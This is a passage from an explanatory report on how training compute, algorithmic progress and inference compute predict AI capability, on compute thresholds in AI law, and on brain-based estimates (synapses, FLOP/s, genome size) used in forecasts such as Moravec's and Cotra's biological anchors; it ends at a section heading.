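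Training compute reflects both model size and the amount of training text, so it should predict test results better than parameter count does. *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* (Denain, 2025), an Epoch AI analysis, found that once models had enough compute to beat random guessing on GPQA Diamond, each tenfold increase was associated with a gain of about 12 points. On hard competition mathematics, the gain was about 17 points, with much more scatter. On both tests, newer models beat older ones trained with the same compute.

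Newer models tend to use more compute, which makes it hard to separate the effect of compute from that of better methods. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* notes that general capability correlates strongly with both training compute and release date. Compute estimates are also often missing for the most interesting models. Denain had none for OpenAI's o1, one of the best models at the time.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) estimates how much compute, release period, developer and the individual model each contributed to MMLU-Pro scores. It covers 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It estimates that, for models from the same developer and release period, ten times as much compute would raise a score of 50% to about 69%, or a score of 90% to about 95%.

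Compute accounted for only 32% of the variation across all the models, and 45% among major developers. Some developers got far more from the same compute than others. DeepSeek was 2.3 times as efficient as small developers, and Microsoft about 60 times. Microsoft's figure is probably so high partly because its small Phi models learn in part from text written by larger models, whose compute this calculation leaves out. Efficiency also varied by a factor of 41 between a developer's better and worse models, even after the team allowed for release date.

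For the very best models, Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90% of performance to compute. They got this figure by breaking down the scores of two models, Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5, not from a correlation across many. The figure depends on a guess about GPT-4.5's compute, since OpenAI hasn't published the model's size or the amount of text it trained on. They estimate that compute rose by a factor of nearly 5,000 between the two models. Llama 2 70B used about 8 × 10²³ FLOP, which would put GPT-4.5 at about 4 × 10²⁷, several times more than outside estimates for any model of that time. If the guess is too high, the share attributed to compute is too high as well. Compute is still very likely the main reason for the better performance, because no developer's efficiency advantage is close to as large as the growth in compute.

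In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimated how high scores go at each level of compute by fitting a curve that 98% of models should fall below. Most of their models had gone through post-training, the further training that teaches a model to follow instructions or reason. At 10²⁴ FLOP, the curve reaches 56% on MMLU-Pro, 54% on hard mathematics and 42% on a graduate-level science test.

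To see whether the limits last, the team fitted the curve to models from one period and checked it on models from the next, over four periods ending in March 2025. On four of six tests, the share of new models above the old curve was within 2 percentage points of the expected share. In mathematics, new models kept exceeding the limit. The periods after the first lasted only three months each, so this isn't a demanding check of stability. Taking compute into account reduced the average error only from 3.6 points, for a single flat limit, to 2.2 points.

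Compute therefore seems a better guide to the best score developers can reach than to any particular model's score. It sets a practical limit on scores, but a new training method can raise that limit, unlike the limit on how many bits a parameter can hold.

These results also suggest that the Densing Law may look so dramatic because much of the gain per parameter came from longer training. In Li's data, scores on GPQA Diamond rose by about 2 points a month at a fixed number of parameters, whereas Zhang and colleagues found little change in the ceiling on a similar test at a fixed amount of compute. The two analyses used different models and dates, but the contrast fits this explanation.

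### Estimates of algorithmic progress

Algorithmic progress means that developers need less compute to reach the same capability. It includes better data and training techniques as well as better algorithms, as Epoch AI's *AI software progress* explains. If a new method does the job with a third of the compute, its compute efficiency gain is 3. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines effective compute as

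effective compute = compute efficiency gain × training compute

A training run of 10²⁵ FLOP with that method would count as 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP of effective compute.

Several estimates put the rate near a threefold gain per year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three, which imply that the compute needed for a fixed result halves every 8 months (Epoch AI), 6 months (Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei) and 7½ months (*The Price of Progress*, 2025). Mertens and colleagues found that progress shared by all developers amounted to a factor of 7.5 between their first and last periods. The midpoints of those periods are about 1.6 years apart, so the gain is a factor of about 3.5 per year.

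The estimates measure different things, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. Epoch AI's estimate covers the compute needed for training. *The Price of Progress* starts from what users pay to run open models and divides out the fall in hardware prices. The compute needed to train a model and the compute needed to run it can fall at different rates. A developer who trains a small model for longer, for instance, uses more compute in training in order to use less when running it.

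Other estimates are much higher. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the AI risk research institute MIRI, tracks the least compute any model has needed to reach a given score. Its preferred weighting gives a 60-fold gain in compute efficiency per year, and the median across score levels gives 16-fold. This measures how quickly others can catch up with a result once somebody has achieved it. Later models may be trained on the outputs of earlier ones, as Microsoft's Phi models were on those of larger models, and in that case someone else has already used some of the compute they save.

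Estimates of algorithmic progress also depend on which model family is used to measure the effect of compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates how much capability rises with compute within one family, then attributes the rest of the improvement over time to algorithmic efficiency. This gives a fivefold efficiency gain per year (95% range 2 to 10) using the first Llama family, and a 20-fold gain (7 to 50) using Llama 3.1. The less a family seems to gain from extra compute, the more of the improvement the method attributes to algorithms.

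All these estimates also treat a gain as a single number. Some methods may save much more compute in large training runs than in small ones, a possibility that Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* examines. A threefold gain measured on small models might then be very different for frontier models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* assumes that the gain is the same at every scale because there is not enough data to test this.

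Catching up is easier to document than progress among the best models. In the Mertens data, the compute needed for a low score on MMLU-Pro (15%, after allowing for guessing) fell 50-fold among major developers, and nearly 8,000-fold when small developers are included. The best scores still came from models that used far more compute than their predecessors.

### Compute spent on answering

Parameter count and training compute don't measure how much computation a model does on each question. Producing a token takes about two floating-point operations (FLOP) per active parameter, so a model with 100 billion active parameters uses about 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP to write 1,000 tokens. A model one tenth the size uses the same amount if it writes 10,000 tokens, most of which might be reasoning that the user never sees.

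Extra inference compute can raise scores a lot. In December 2024, the ARC Prize Foundation tested an early version of OpenAI's o3 on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. The model scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much compute. Its parameters were presumably the same in both runs, so size can't explain the difference.

Thinking for longer helps much less on obscure facts. Li compared 30 models with and without a thinking mode and found an average gain of only 2.3 points. The gain was largest on moderately obscure questions and disappeared on the hardest. Reasoning may help a model retrieve a fact it has only partly stored, but it can't supply one that was never stored.

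Because inference compute varies so much, cost per result is often more informative than size. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. In its example, the cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test fell much faster, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18 months, a 750-fold drop.

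The same thing happens within one company's products. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, reported in November 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol matched the overall score of the earlier GPT-6 Astra at about 15% of the cost per task (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...*). Sol might have fewer active parameters, write fewer tokens or run on cheaper hardware, but OpenAI doesn't publish the counts needed to tell which.

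### A model with seven million parameters

The most extreme case of a small model beating large ones is the Tiny Recursive Model, which Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau of Samsung introduced in *Less is More* (2025). It has 7 million parameters, around a hundred-thousandth as many as the largest open models. It keeps a draft answer and working notes, and repeatedly runs both through the same two-layer network to improve them. The paper reported 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general language model, had scored 37% and 5%.

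The two-layer network solved 87% of difficult sudoku puzzles, while a four-layer version with more parameters solved 80%. There were only about 1,000 training puzzles, and a larger network can more easily memorise them instead of learning how to solve new ones.

Later checks confirmed that the model works but made it look less general. The ARC Prize Foundation measured scores of 40% and 6% on puzzles that it keeps private. During training, the model learns from each puzzle's worked examples, and each puzzle has its own identity code. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) found that replacing this code with a blank or random one reduced accuracy to zero. The model also attempts about 1,000 altered versions of each puzzle and takes a vote, which added about 11 points over a single attempt.

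The Tiny Recursive Model shows that a narrow skill may need very few parameters, which fits Li's distinction between skills and facts. But it can't write a sentence or answer a question about history, so it doesn't show that a small model could replace a large one across the range of tasks people give language models. Specialised training can similarly help language models. *Condensing Law of Security Information* (Tan, Cui and colleagues, 2026) found that a fairly small model trained for security tasks beat larger general ones on a set of them, though the study tested only twelve models.

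### Compute thresholds in law

The EU's AI Act nevertheless presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is among the most capable. Its developer must notify the Commission, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft, unless the developer successfully contests that presumption. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies somebody else's model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

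California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. Developers of models above it must publish information about each model when they release it, and those with annual revenue over $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, uses the same figure and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

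Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argue for such rules in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). Compute correlates with capability, developers can estimate it before training starts, and measuring it costs far less than testing a model for dangerous abilities. Developers also can't easily use less compute to stay under a threshold without giving up some capability. Heim and Koessler recommend that regulators use compute only as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look, then base safety requirements on tests of what those models can do.

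Sara Hooker, who led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, argues against fixed compute thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She points out that Llama 3 8B outperformed Falcon 180B, a model more than 20 times its size released only the year before. She also argues that fixed thresholds ignore inference compute, and that the relationship between compute and risk changes too quickly for any number to last. If governments do use thresholds, she would prefer ones that are adjusted to current models and combined with other measures of risk.

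Which argument is more convincing depends on the threshold's purpose. Training compute is a reasonable first filter for finding the most capable current models, since developers have mostly built such models by using more compute. Finding every model above a fixed level of ability is much harder. EU negotiators settled on a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in December 2023. If efficiency has tripled each year since then, a developer could now match a 10²⁵ FLOP model from that time with about 4 × 10²³ FLOP. A model with dangerous skills in one narrow area might need even less.

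A fixed threshold can also cover too many models. As compute gets cheaper, more developers will use over 10²⁵ FLOP to train models that are no longer exceptional. The AI Act allows the Commission to change its threshold as algorithms and hardware improve. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and annually after that, whether to update the state's definition of a frontier model.

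## Converting brains and genomes into AI quantities

Brains and language models have different components, so anyone who compares them has to convert biological quantities into AI ones. The most popular conversion counts each synapse as a parameter. Others convert the brain's activity into operations per second, or the length of the genome into the amount of information needed to design a brain.

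### Synapses as parameters

Most parameters in an artificial network set the strength of a connection between two units. Synapses also differ in strength, so it seems natural to equate synapses with parameters. But estimates of the number of synapses vary widely, mainly because people multiply a neuron count by a rough guess at the number per neuron.

| Brain | Calculation | Synapses |
|---|---|---|
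| Human cortex, low estimate | 16 billion neurons × 1,000 | 16 trillion |
| Human cortex, from spines | – | about 100 trillion |
| Whole human brain | 86 billion neurons × 7,000 | about 600 trillion |
| Cat | 800 million neurons × 2,000 | 1.6 trillion |

The middle human figure, from *Unraveling Brain Microcircuits, Dendritic Spines, and Synaptic Processing Using Multiple Complementary Approaches*, is a count of spines, the small bumps on a neuron's branches where many synapses form. The highest, from Stone (2024) in *AI versus the human brain*, is probably too high, because most of the brain's neurons are tiny cells in the cerebellum that receive only about five synapses each. Assuming 7,000 synapses for each of the 16 billion neurons in the cortex alone gives 112 trillion, close to the spine count.

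Multiplying the number of neurons by the number of synapses per neuron can also count every synapse twice. *On human nanoscale synaptome* halves this product because each synapse joins two neurons. Halving is correct if the number per neuron includes both incoming and outgoing synapses, but wrong if it includes only incoming ones.

The figure for the cat comes from Yann LeCun, then Meta's AI chief, who compared it with the size of the largest language models in an interview quoted in Language Log's *LLM vs. a cat?* (2024). GPT-4 reportedly consisted of eight models with 220 billion parameters each, or 1.76 trillion in total, which is close to the cat's figure. LeCun thought GPT-4 was less smart than a cat and concluded that AI was "missing something conceptually big".

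The close match depends on his choice of 2,000 synapses per neuron. With Stone's 7,000, the cat would have 5.6 trillion synapses, over three times GPT-4's reported parameter count. The comparison also needs a test of intelligence that suits both cats and language models. Mark Liberman, who wrote the Language Log post, points out that cats can't summarise the news, and a commenter adds that much of a cat's brain handles vision and movement.

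Others use the same conversion to argue that models need to be much larger. *Physical Foundation Models* (2026) starts from about 10¹⁴ synapses in the human brain and notes that real neurons behave in more complex ways than artificial ones. It suggests that human-level AI may therefore need 10¹⁵ parameters, or perhaps 10¹⁸ or 10²¹, but a range that wide gives developers almost no guidance.

### How the two units differ

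A model's parameters normally stay fixed after training, while synapses keep changing with experience. Stone explains that a biological neuron's output depends on the signals it received in the recent past, whereas a typical artificial unit responds only to its current input. A language model can use earlier text only because that text is part of its input.

Models also reuse their parameters far more than brains reuse synapses. A language model without separate experts reuses every parameter for each token. An image model can apply one small set of parameters to every part of a picture, while a brain needs separate synapses for different parts of the visual field. A brain might therefore need many more synapses than a model needs parameters to do the same job.

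In a brain, information lies in which neurons are connected as well as in how strong the connections are, because a neuron in the cortex connects to only a tiny fraction of the others. Many artificial networks connect every unit in one layer to every unit in the next, so their parameters record only the strength of each connection.

The largest models also train on roughly 10,000 to 100,000 times as many words as a person encounters by adulthood. *Hostages* (2026) puts the models' training text at about 10¹³ words or tokens and the person's total at 10⁸ to 10⁹ words.

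Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has used connection counts to argue that models may now learn better than brains. According to Fortune (2023), he said that the technology behind ChatGPT had between 500 billion and a trillion connections, compared with the brain's 100 trillion, yet GPT-4 knew "hundreds of times more" than any one person. In an interview quoted by Digital Scholarship, he inferred that a chatbot has "a much better way of getting knowledge into those connections".

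Suppose a model holds 200 times as much knowledge as a person in a hundredth as many connections. It then holds 20,000 times as much knowledge per connection. But if it was trained on at least 10,000 times as much text as the person has read, the person has learned at least 50 times as much per word. This calculation is crude because people learn from more than words, but it shows that Hinton's comparison can't distinguish a better learning method from much more training text.

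Brains may also use extra synapses to make up for limited experience. In Hoffmann's scaling formula, adding parameters can partly compensate for a shortage of training text, though nobody knows whether anything similar holds for brains.

Hinton also compared a language model with a whole brain, most of which does things other than language. The two classic language areas take up perhaps 6% of the cortex. On the cortical estimates above, they contain 1 to 6 trillion synapses, which is not far from the number of parameters in the largest language models. But people also store knowledge about the world outside those areas, so counting only their synapses probably understates the gap between brains and models. Models seem to store more written facts per parameter than people do per synapse, but they might still need at least as many parameters as a brain has synapses to do everything a brain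 does.

### Operations per second

Another approach is to ask how fast a computer would have to be to match a brain. For *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts. He sought a speed, in FLOP/s, that would be enough for a computer with the right software to perform any cognitive task a human brain can. This doesn't assume that the brain itself does anything like floating-point arithmetic.

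Carlsmith's shorter account, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), compares the problem to planning a brick bridge by studying an old steel one. An engineer might work out that 100,000 bricks would do the same job as the steel, but fewer might also be enough, and it makes little sense to ask how many bricks the steel bridge is "equivalent" to.

Carlsmith considered four methods, some of which gave several estimates.

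| Method | Main assumption | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic | Copying the signals between cells is enough | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |
| Functional, simple retina model | The retina only detects edges and motion | 10¹² to 10¹⁵ |
| Functional, neural network model of the retina | The network needs no more computation than the retina's job requires | 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ |
| Functional, visual cortex | Classifying images takes up a known share of the cortex's capacity | 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |
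| Limit | Each operation erases at least one bit | at most 7 × 10²¹ |
| Communication, graphics chip | Computing power goes with the capacity to move data | 10¹⁴ or less |
| Communication, supercomputers | Brains and supercomputers balance the two similarly | 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |

The mechanistic method, on which Carlsmith relies most, starts by multiplying three numbers:

synapses × signals per synapse per second × FLOP per signal

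Multiplying 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses by 0.1 to 1 signals per second and 1 to 100 FLOP per signal gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for the human brain. The highest figure is 10,000 times the lowest. Uncertainty about the number of synapses accounts for only a factor of ten, so even a perfect count would leave a thousandfold range.

The same range covers the computation that determines whether each neuron fires, at 100 to a million FLOP/s for each of 10¹¹ neurons. Carlsmith assumes that it also covers learning, and that other signals, such as drifting chemicals, would add little to the total. Such chemicals matter in worms, but simulating them could still take little compute because they generally act more slowly and less precisely than synapses.

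If each neuron needed a network as large as the one Beniaguev's team used to imitate a rat neuron, the whole brain would require about 10²¹ FLOP/s. The model from Spieler's team is a thousand times smaller, which would bring the total nearer to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s if the computation fell in proportion. Redundancy among neurons could reduce the requirement to below 10¹³ FLOP/s, and Carlsmith finds the arguments for lower numbers stronger overall.

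The functional method estimates the computation needed for a job that a computer can do roughly as well as part of the brain, then scales it up to the whole brain. For the visual cortex, Carlsmith used an image classifier that needs about 10⁹ FLOP per picture. At a human pace of ten pictures a second, that is 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. The middle estimate assumes that fully human-level performance takes 100 times as much, or 10¹² FLOP/s, and that this task uses between 0.01% and 0.1% of the brain's capacity. Dividing by those shares gives 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s for the whole brain. Carlsmith calls these assumptions "very made-up".

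The estimates from the retina depend just as heavily on what the retina is assumed to do. If it only detects edges and motion, as the roboticist Hans Moravec assumed, 10⁹ calculations per second are enough. Estimates based on neural networks that predict the retina's actual signals are 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, at least 10,000 times as high.

The limit method uses Landauer's principle, a law of physics about the least energy needed to erase one bit of information:

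energy = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At body temperature the minimum is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so the brain's 20 watts could power at most 7 × 10²¹ erasures per second. An ordinary computer on the same power could do no more operations per second than that, since each operation erases at least one bit. But in theory a system can do complex computations with very few erasures, so this is not a strict upper bound on what a computer would need to match the brain.

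The communication method compares how much information brains and computers can move around. The research project AI Impacts estimated that the brain sends 2 × 10¹³ to 6 × 10¹⁴ signals through synapses per second. The supercomputers it examined had about 500 to 600 FLOP/s of computing power for each comparable step per second, and multiplying the two figures gives the last row of the table. Carlsmith hadn't checked these figures. Like the mechanistic estimate, this one depends on synapse counts and firing rates, so the overlap between their ranges is only weak confirmation.

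Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to match the human brain, and that there is a less than 10% chance that more than 10²¹ is needed. A model with 100 billion active parameters that writes 50 tokens a second runs at 10¹³ FLOP/s, by the usual rule of two operations per active parameter per token. That is the bottom of the mechanistic range, but it doesn't make the model nearly a brain, because the estimates don't cover how to find the right software.

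They also leave out memory. Carlsmith cites the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich, who lacked the roughly 10,000 terabytes needed to store every synapse in his brain simulation, so he had to regenerate the simulated anatomy at every time step.

### Why the genome can't list the brain's wiring

Each position in a DNA sequence holds one of four bases, so it can store two bits. The human genome has about 3.1 billion bases, so it can store about 6.2 billion bits, or 775 megabytes. That is only about one bit for every 16,000 of the brain's 10¹⁴ synapses.

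A complete list of connections would need far more than one bit per synapse. In *A critique of pure learning*, Zador (2019) calculates that picking one neuron out of 10¹¹ takes log₂ 10¹¹, or about 37 bits. Listing the targets of 10¹⁴ synapses therefore takes 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, not counting the strength of each synapse. That is about 600,000 times the capacity of the genome. Zador and *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) both put the gap at six orders of magnitude or more, slightly higher than these numbers give.

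The genome of the worm *C. elegans* can hold about 200 million bits, far more than the roughly 90,000 needed for a table showing whether each of its 302 neurons connects to each of the others. The human genome is only about 30 times as long, but the human brain has nearly 300 million times as many neurons, so the human genome could not hold the equivalent table.

The human genome must therefore contain rules for growing a brain. A rule can be very short, such as "connect to your four nearest neighbours", which would wire a grid of any size. More useful rules might connect neurons whose surfaces carry matching molecules, or repeat the same small circuit many times.

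Genome length sets only a loose upper bound on the genetic information that specifies the brain, since much human DNA has nothing to do with the brain. Zador adds that humans could apparently have evolved a longer genome, as the lungfish did.

### Kurzweil and Myers

In August 2010 the futurist Ray Kurzweil used the size of the genome to argue that the brain's design is fairly simple. He estimated that software could shrink the genome from 800 million bytes to about 50 million by removing its repetition. He assigned half of that to the brain, which is 25 million bytes, or about a million lines of code. The biologist PZ Myers attacked this argument in a post that Gizmodo republished.

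Myers replied that the genome doesn't contain the brain's design. It contains molecular tools and DNA that controls when cells use them, and the brain takes shape as cells interact during development. Kurzweil answered that he had never proposed to work out the brain from the genome. He had claimed that the genome limits how much information the brain can contain before it interacts with its environment.

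Myers (2010), in *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain*, rejected that too. If a small amount of information starts a process and later events add more, the starting amount doesn't limit how complex the result can be. Similarly, you can't work out how much information is in the programs and games that run on a computer chip by counting its transistors.

Skepticblog's *Kurzweil vs Myers on Brain Complexity* (2010) also questions whether a brain exists as such before it interacts with its environment. For example, the visual cortex needs visual stimulation to develop properly, and the ability to combine the views from both eyes requires seeing with both. The post mostly agrees with Myers but calls him too harsh.

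Kurzweil's limit is valid for what the DNA sequence itself contributes, but a million lines of code would not be enough to build a brain. Genetic instructions work only inside a living cell, which already has the machinery to carry them out, and in a body that supplies chemical signals and experience. A programmer running the instructions on a computer would have to supply all of that as well. A short set of instructions can also be extremely hard to discover or understand.

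Myers's reply also has a weakness. He says that each large neuron in the cortex is as unique as a snowflake, that the differences matter, and that the genome doesn't specify them. If so, they must come from experience or from chance. Chance differences can't be essential in their exact form, because other people's brains work without them. Someone building a working brain, rather than a copy of a particular person's, wouldn't need to reproduce them. Differences that come from experience are a better reason to think that an adult brain contains far more information than its genome.

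### Squeezing a network through a small genome

Animals that can do a lot soon after birth lend some support to Kurzweil's view. Zador notes that spiders are born ready to hunt and that a colt can walk within hours of birth. Deer mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig the burrows typical of their own. Compact genetic rules can evidently produce specific abilities.

Zador calls the gap between genome and wiring the "genomic bottleneck", and suggests that it may be useful. A genome that can't record every detail has to keep rules that apply widely. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, tested the idea with artificial networks:

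1. They gave every unit in a large network a label made of ones and zeros, and briefly trained the network on a task.
2. They trained a much smaller network, the "genome", to predict the strength of each connection from the labels of the two units it joined.
3. They reset the large network's connections to the predicted strengths and repeated the process, 500 times for the digit task.

They then tested the large network with the connections the small one had generated, before any further training. Random guessing would score 10% on both tasks.

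| Task | Compression | Score before training | Score of a fully trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Colour photographs in ten categories | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

In a video game, performance before training was nearly perfect even with about 3,500-fold compression. Shuffling the generated connection strengths in the digit network reduced its score before training to chance, so the small network had encoded more than the typical strength of a connection.

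Networks compressed through the bottleneck started from a higher score but then learned no faster than others. A small network trained on digits gave no advantage in recognising clothes, and learning was slightly slower than from a random start. The first layers of networks trained on photographs, however, transferred well to pictures of house numbers. With only the first layer transferred, a compressed version reached 50% accuracy in 3.2 rounds of training, compared with 4.8 for an uncompressed one.

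These experiments show that a few thousand numbers can specify a much larger working network, so a small genome doesn't rule out detailed inborn abilities. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) found that the bottleneck also made the connections in networks with internal loops much more compressible without hurting performance. But even 3,500-fold compression is far short of the 600,000-fold gap in humans. The method of Shuvaev and colleagues also feeds learned connection strengths back into the genome, which real animals can't do.

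### The genome anchor

If a genome can produce a brain through compact rules, perhaps an AI model with few parameters could also do a great deal of computation. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) used this idea to estimate the compute needed to train transformative AI (TAI), which is AI with an impact at least as large as that of the Industrial Revolution.

The "genome anchor", one of several biological anchors in that report, gives a transformative model one parameter for each byte in the human genome, or about 750 million. The formula for the training compute is

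training compute = F × H × D

F is the number of operations the model uses to process what a person takes in during one second. Cotra sets it at 10¹⁶, ten times her central estimate for the brain. H is the number of such seconds needed to tell whether a change improved the model. D is the number of trials needed, which grows with the number of parameters.

For the genome anchor, H is between 1 and 32 years, because natural selection acts on a genome only through how well its owner survives and reproduces. The median result is about 3 × 10³³ FLOP. If H is about five years, that corresponds to roughly two billion trials, or two to three per parameter.

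Cotra doubted that researchers could soon design a model that uses each parameter for about 13 million operations per second of human-speed activity. Typical networks use 1 to 100 operations per parameter each time they run. If such a design were easy to find, developers would probably already have used it to save money. Cotra took a looser reading more seriously, in which an ordinary network has many more parameters but genome length limits how much it must learn from years-long trials. According to Epoch AI, Cotra gave the genome anchor a weight of only 10% in the overall forecast.

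Cotra also applied the idea to mice, whose genomes are about as long as ours. A mouse-sized model would need 10¹¹ operations per second of experience. With one hour-long trial for each of 750 million parameters, training would take 2.7 × 10²³ FLOP, less than half of what DeepMind later used to train Chinchilla, and would cost about $2.25 million at 2020 prices. Yet in 2020 nobody had a model that could learn a complex new game within minutes of play, as a person can, and Cotra counted this as substantial evidence against the anchor.

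The mouse example also illustrates the C-value paradox. If genome length sets the number of parameters, a mouse and a human need the same number, and the fork fern with the largest known genome, which has no brain, would need 40 billion. Cotra acknowledges that a more careful version would count only the DNA that matters for building a brain. Kurzweil's guess of 25 million bytes would cut the number of parameters 30-fold. By contrast, Cotra gets about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters for human-level AI, close to the number of synapses, by starting from the brain's computation and assuming that the model resembles today's neural networks. This is 400,000 times the count based on the full genome.

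## Forecasts of AI dates from brain-based estimates

Since at least the 1980s, forecasters have tried to predict when computers will be powerful enough for human-level AI. They use the brain to estimate how much computing power is needed, then use the rate at which computers are improving to work out the year when that much will be available.

### Moravec's forecast for 2010

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted "strong AI", or human-level AI, by about 2010. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021) retells the argument. Moravec scaled up his estimate for the retina to get 10¹³ operations per second for the whole brain. He then extended a graph of computer speeds to predict that the best supercomputers would run that fast by about 2010.

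Rapid growth in computing seemed to make the forecast robust to errors in the brain estimate. If computers double in speed every year, they become 100 times faster in under seven years, so even underestimating the brain's computing power by a factor of 100 would delay the date only to 2017. Supercomputers did reach 10¹³ operations per second before 2010, but human-level AI didn't follow.

Moravec's figure covers only the computation needed to run a mind, and training one takes far more. Training Chinchilla, a 2022 language model, took about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP, which a computer doing 10¹³ FLOP/s would need nearly 1,900 years to complete.

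Other forecasters used the same method with different numbers. In 2001 Ray Kurzweil estimated that the brain performs 2 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, 2,000 times Moravec's figure, and expected a $1,000 computer to match it in 2023. Yudkowsky also recalls that in about 2006 someone on the internet added up the operations in all the animal brains that had ever existed, got a total of about 10⁴³, and concluded that human-level AI was a long way off.

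### How Biological Anchors works

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on biological anchors forecasts when a developer could afford to train a transformative model. It first estimates how much compute the training would require with 2020 algorithms, then projects when that much compute will be affordable.

For the first step, Cotra used six biological anchors and weighted each by how plausible she found it, according to Epoch AI's summary of the report.

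| Anchor | What sets the requirement | Approximate median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-like model, with trials of 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | A model with one parameter per byte of the genome | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | A brain-like model, with trials of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
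| Neural network, long horizon | A brain-like model, with trials of 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | All the computation in nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The weights add up to 90%. Cotra kept the other 10% for the possibility that all six anchors are much too low.

The lifetime anchor bases the computation needed to train transformative AI on the computation a human brain performs while growing up. At Cotra's central estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a brain performs about 10²⁴ operations in 32 years, or roughly a billion seconds. Cotra's median for the training requirement is 10,000 times higher, partly because human technology is usually less efficient than its natural counterpart. A low figure also implied a substantial chance of getting transformative AI from a training run the size of AlphaStar's, which produced only a program that played the video game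 StarCraft II.

The neural network anchors have 65% of the weight between them. Like the genome anchor, they multiply the model's operations per second by the length of each trial and the number of trials. But they assume that the model has as many parameters for its speed as today's networks do, about 3 × 10¹⁴. With 30-second trials and one trial per parameter, the calculation is

10¹⁶ × 30 × 3 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 10³² FLOP

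People read three or four words a second, so a 30-second trial for a language model covers about 100 words.

The three neural network anchors differ only in the length of each trial, which Cotra calls the horizon. A model that answers true-or-false questions about a sentence gets feedback after one sentence, while one that learns to run a company might not get any for months. Cotra considered the horizon her largest source of uncertainty, and it ranges over a factor of a billion.

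For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumed that neurons have existed for about 10¹⁶ seconds, that about 10²¹ animals were alive at any time, and that the average animal's nervous system, like a nematode worm's, performed 10⁴ FLOP/s. The product is 10⁴¹ FLOP.

Some later accounts give this anchor as 10⁴⁵ FLOP. That figure matches a separate estimate by Ege Erdil, which Ahuja and Schmidt describe in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*. Erdil took the total energy the Earth has received from the Sun and calculated how many operations it could power at the theoretical limit of efficiency. Ahuja and Schmidt point out that living things are far less efficient. Using the efficiency of a human brain or body instead, they got 2 × 10⁴⁰ to 6 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP, slightly below Cotra's figure.

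Other critics say that anyone rerunning evolution would have to simulate the animals' environment too. Simulating the whole Earth in molecular detail would take 10⁶⁰ FLOP, by one estimate. The evolution anchor therefore depends much more on what people choose to include than on any measurement of animals.

### When the compute becomes affordable

Cotra expected spending on the largest training runs to rise quickly until 2025, then double every two years up to a limit of 1% of the largest economy's GDP. She expected the price of computation to halve about every two and a half years, until it had fallen a millionfold. Every two to three years, better algorithms would halve the compute needed for a given result.

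Together, these trends determine the growth of effective compute. Taking two and a half years for the algorithms, yearly growth after 2025 would be

1.41 (spending) × 1.32 (prices) × 1.32 (algorithms) ≈ 2.5

Cotra combined this growth with the anchors' range of requirements and estimated an 8% chance that a transformative model would be affordable before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid sounding too precise.

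### Yudkowsky's objection

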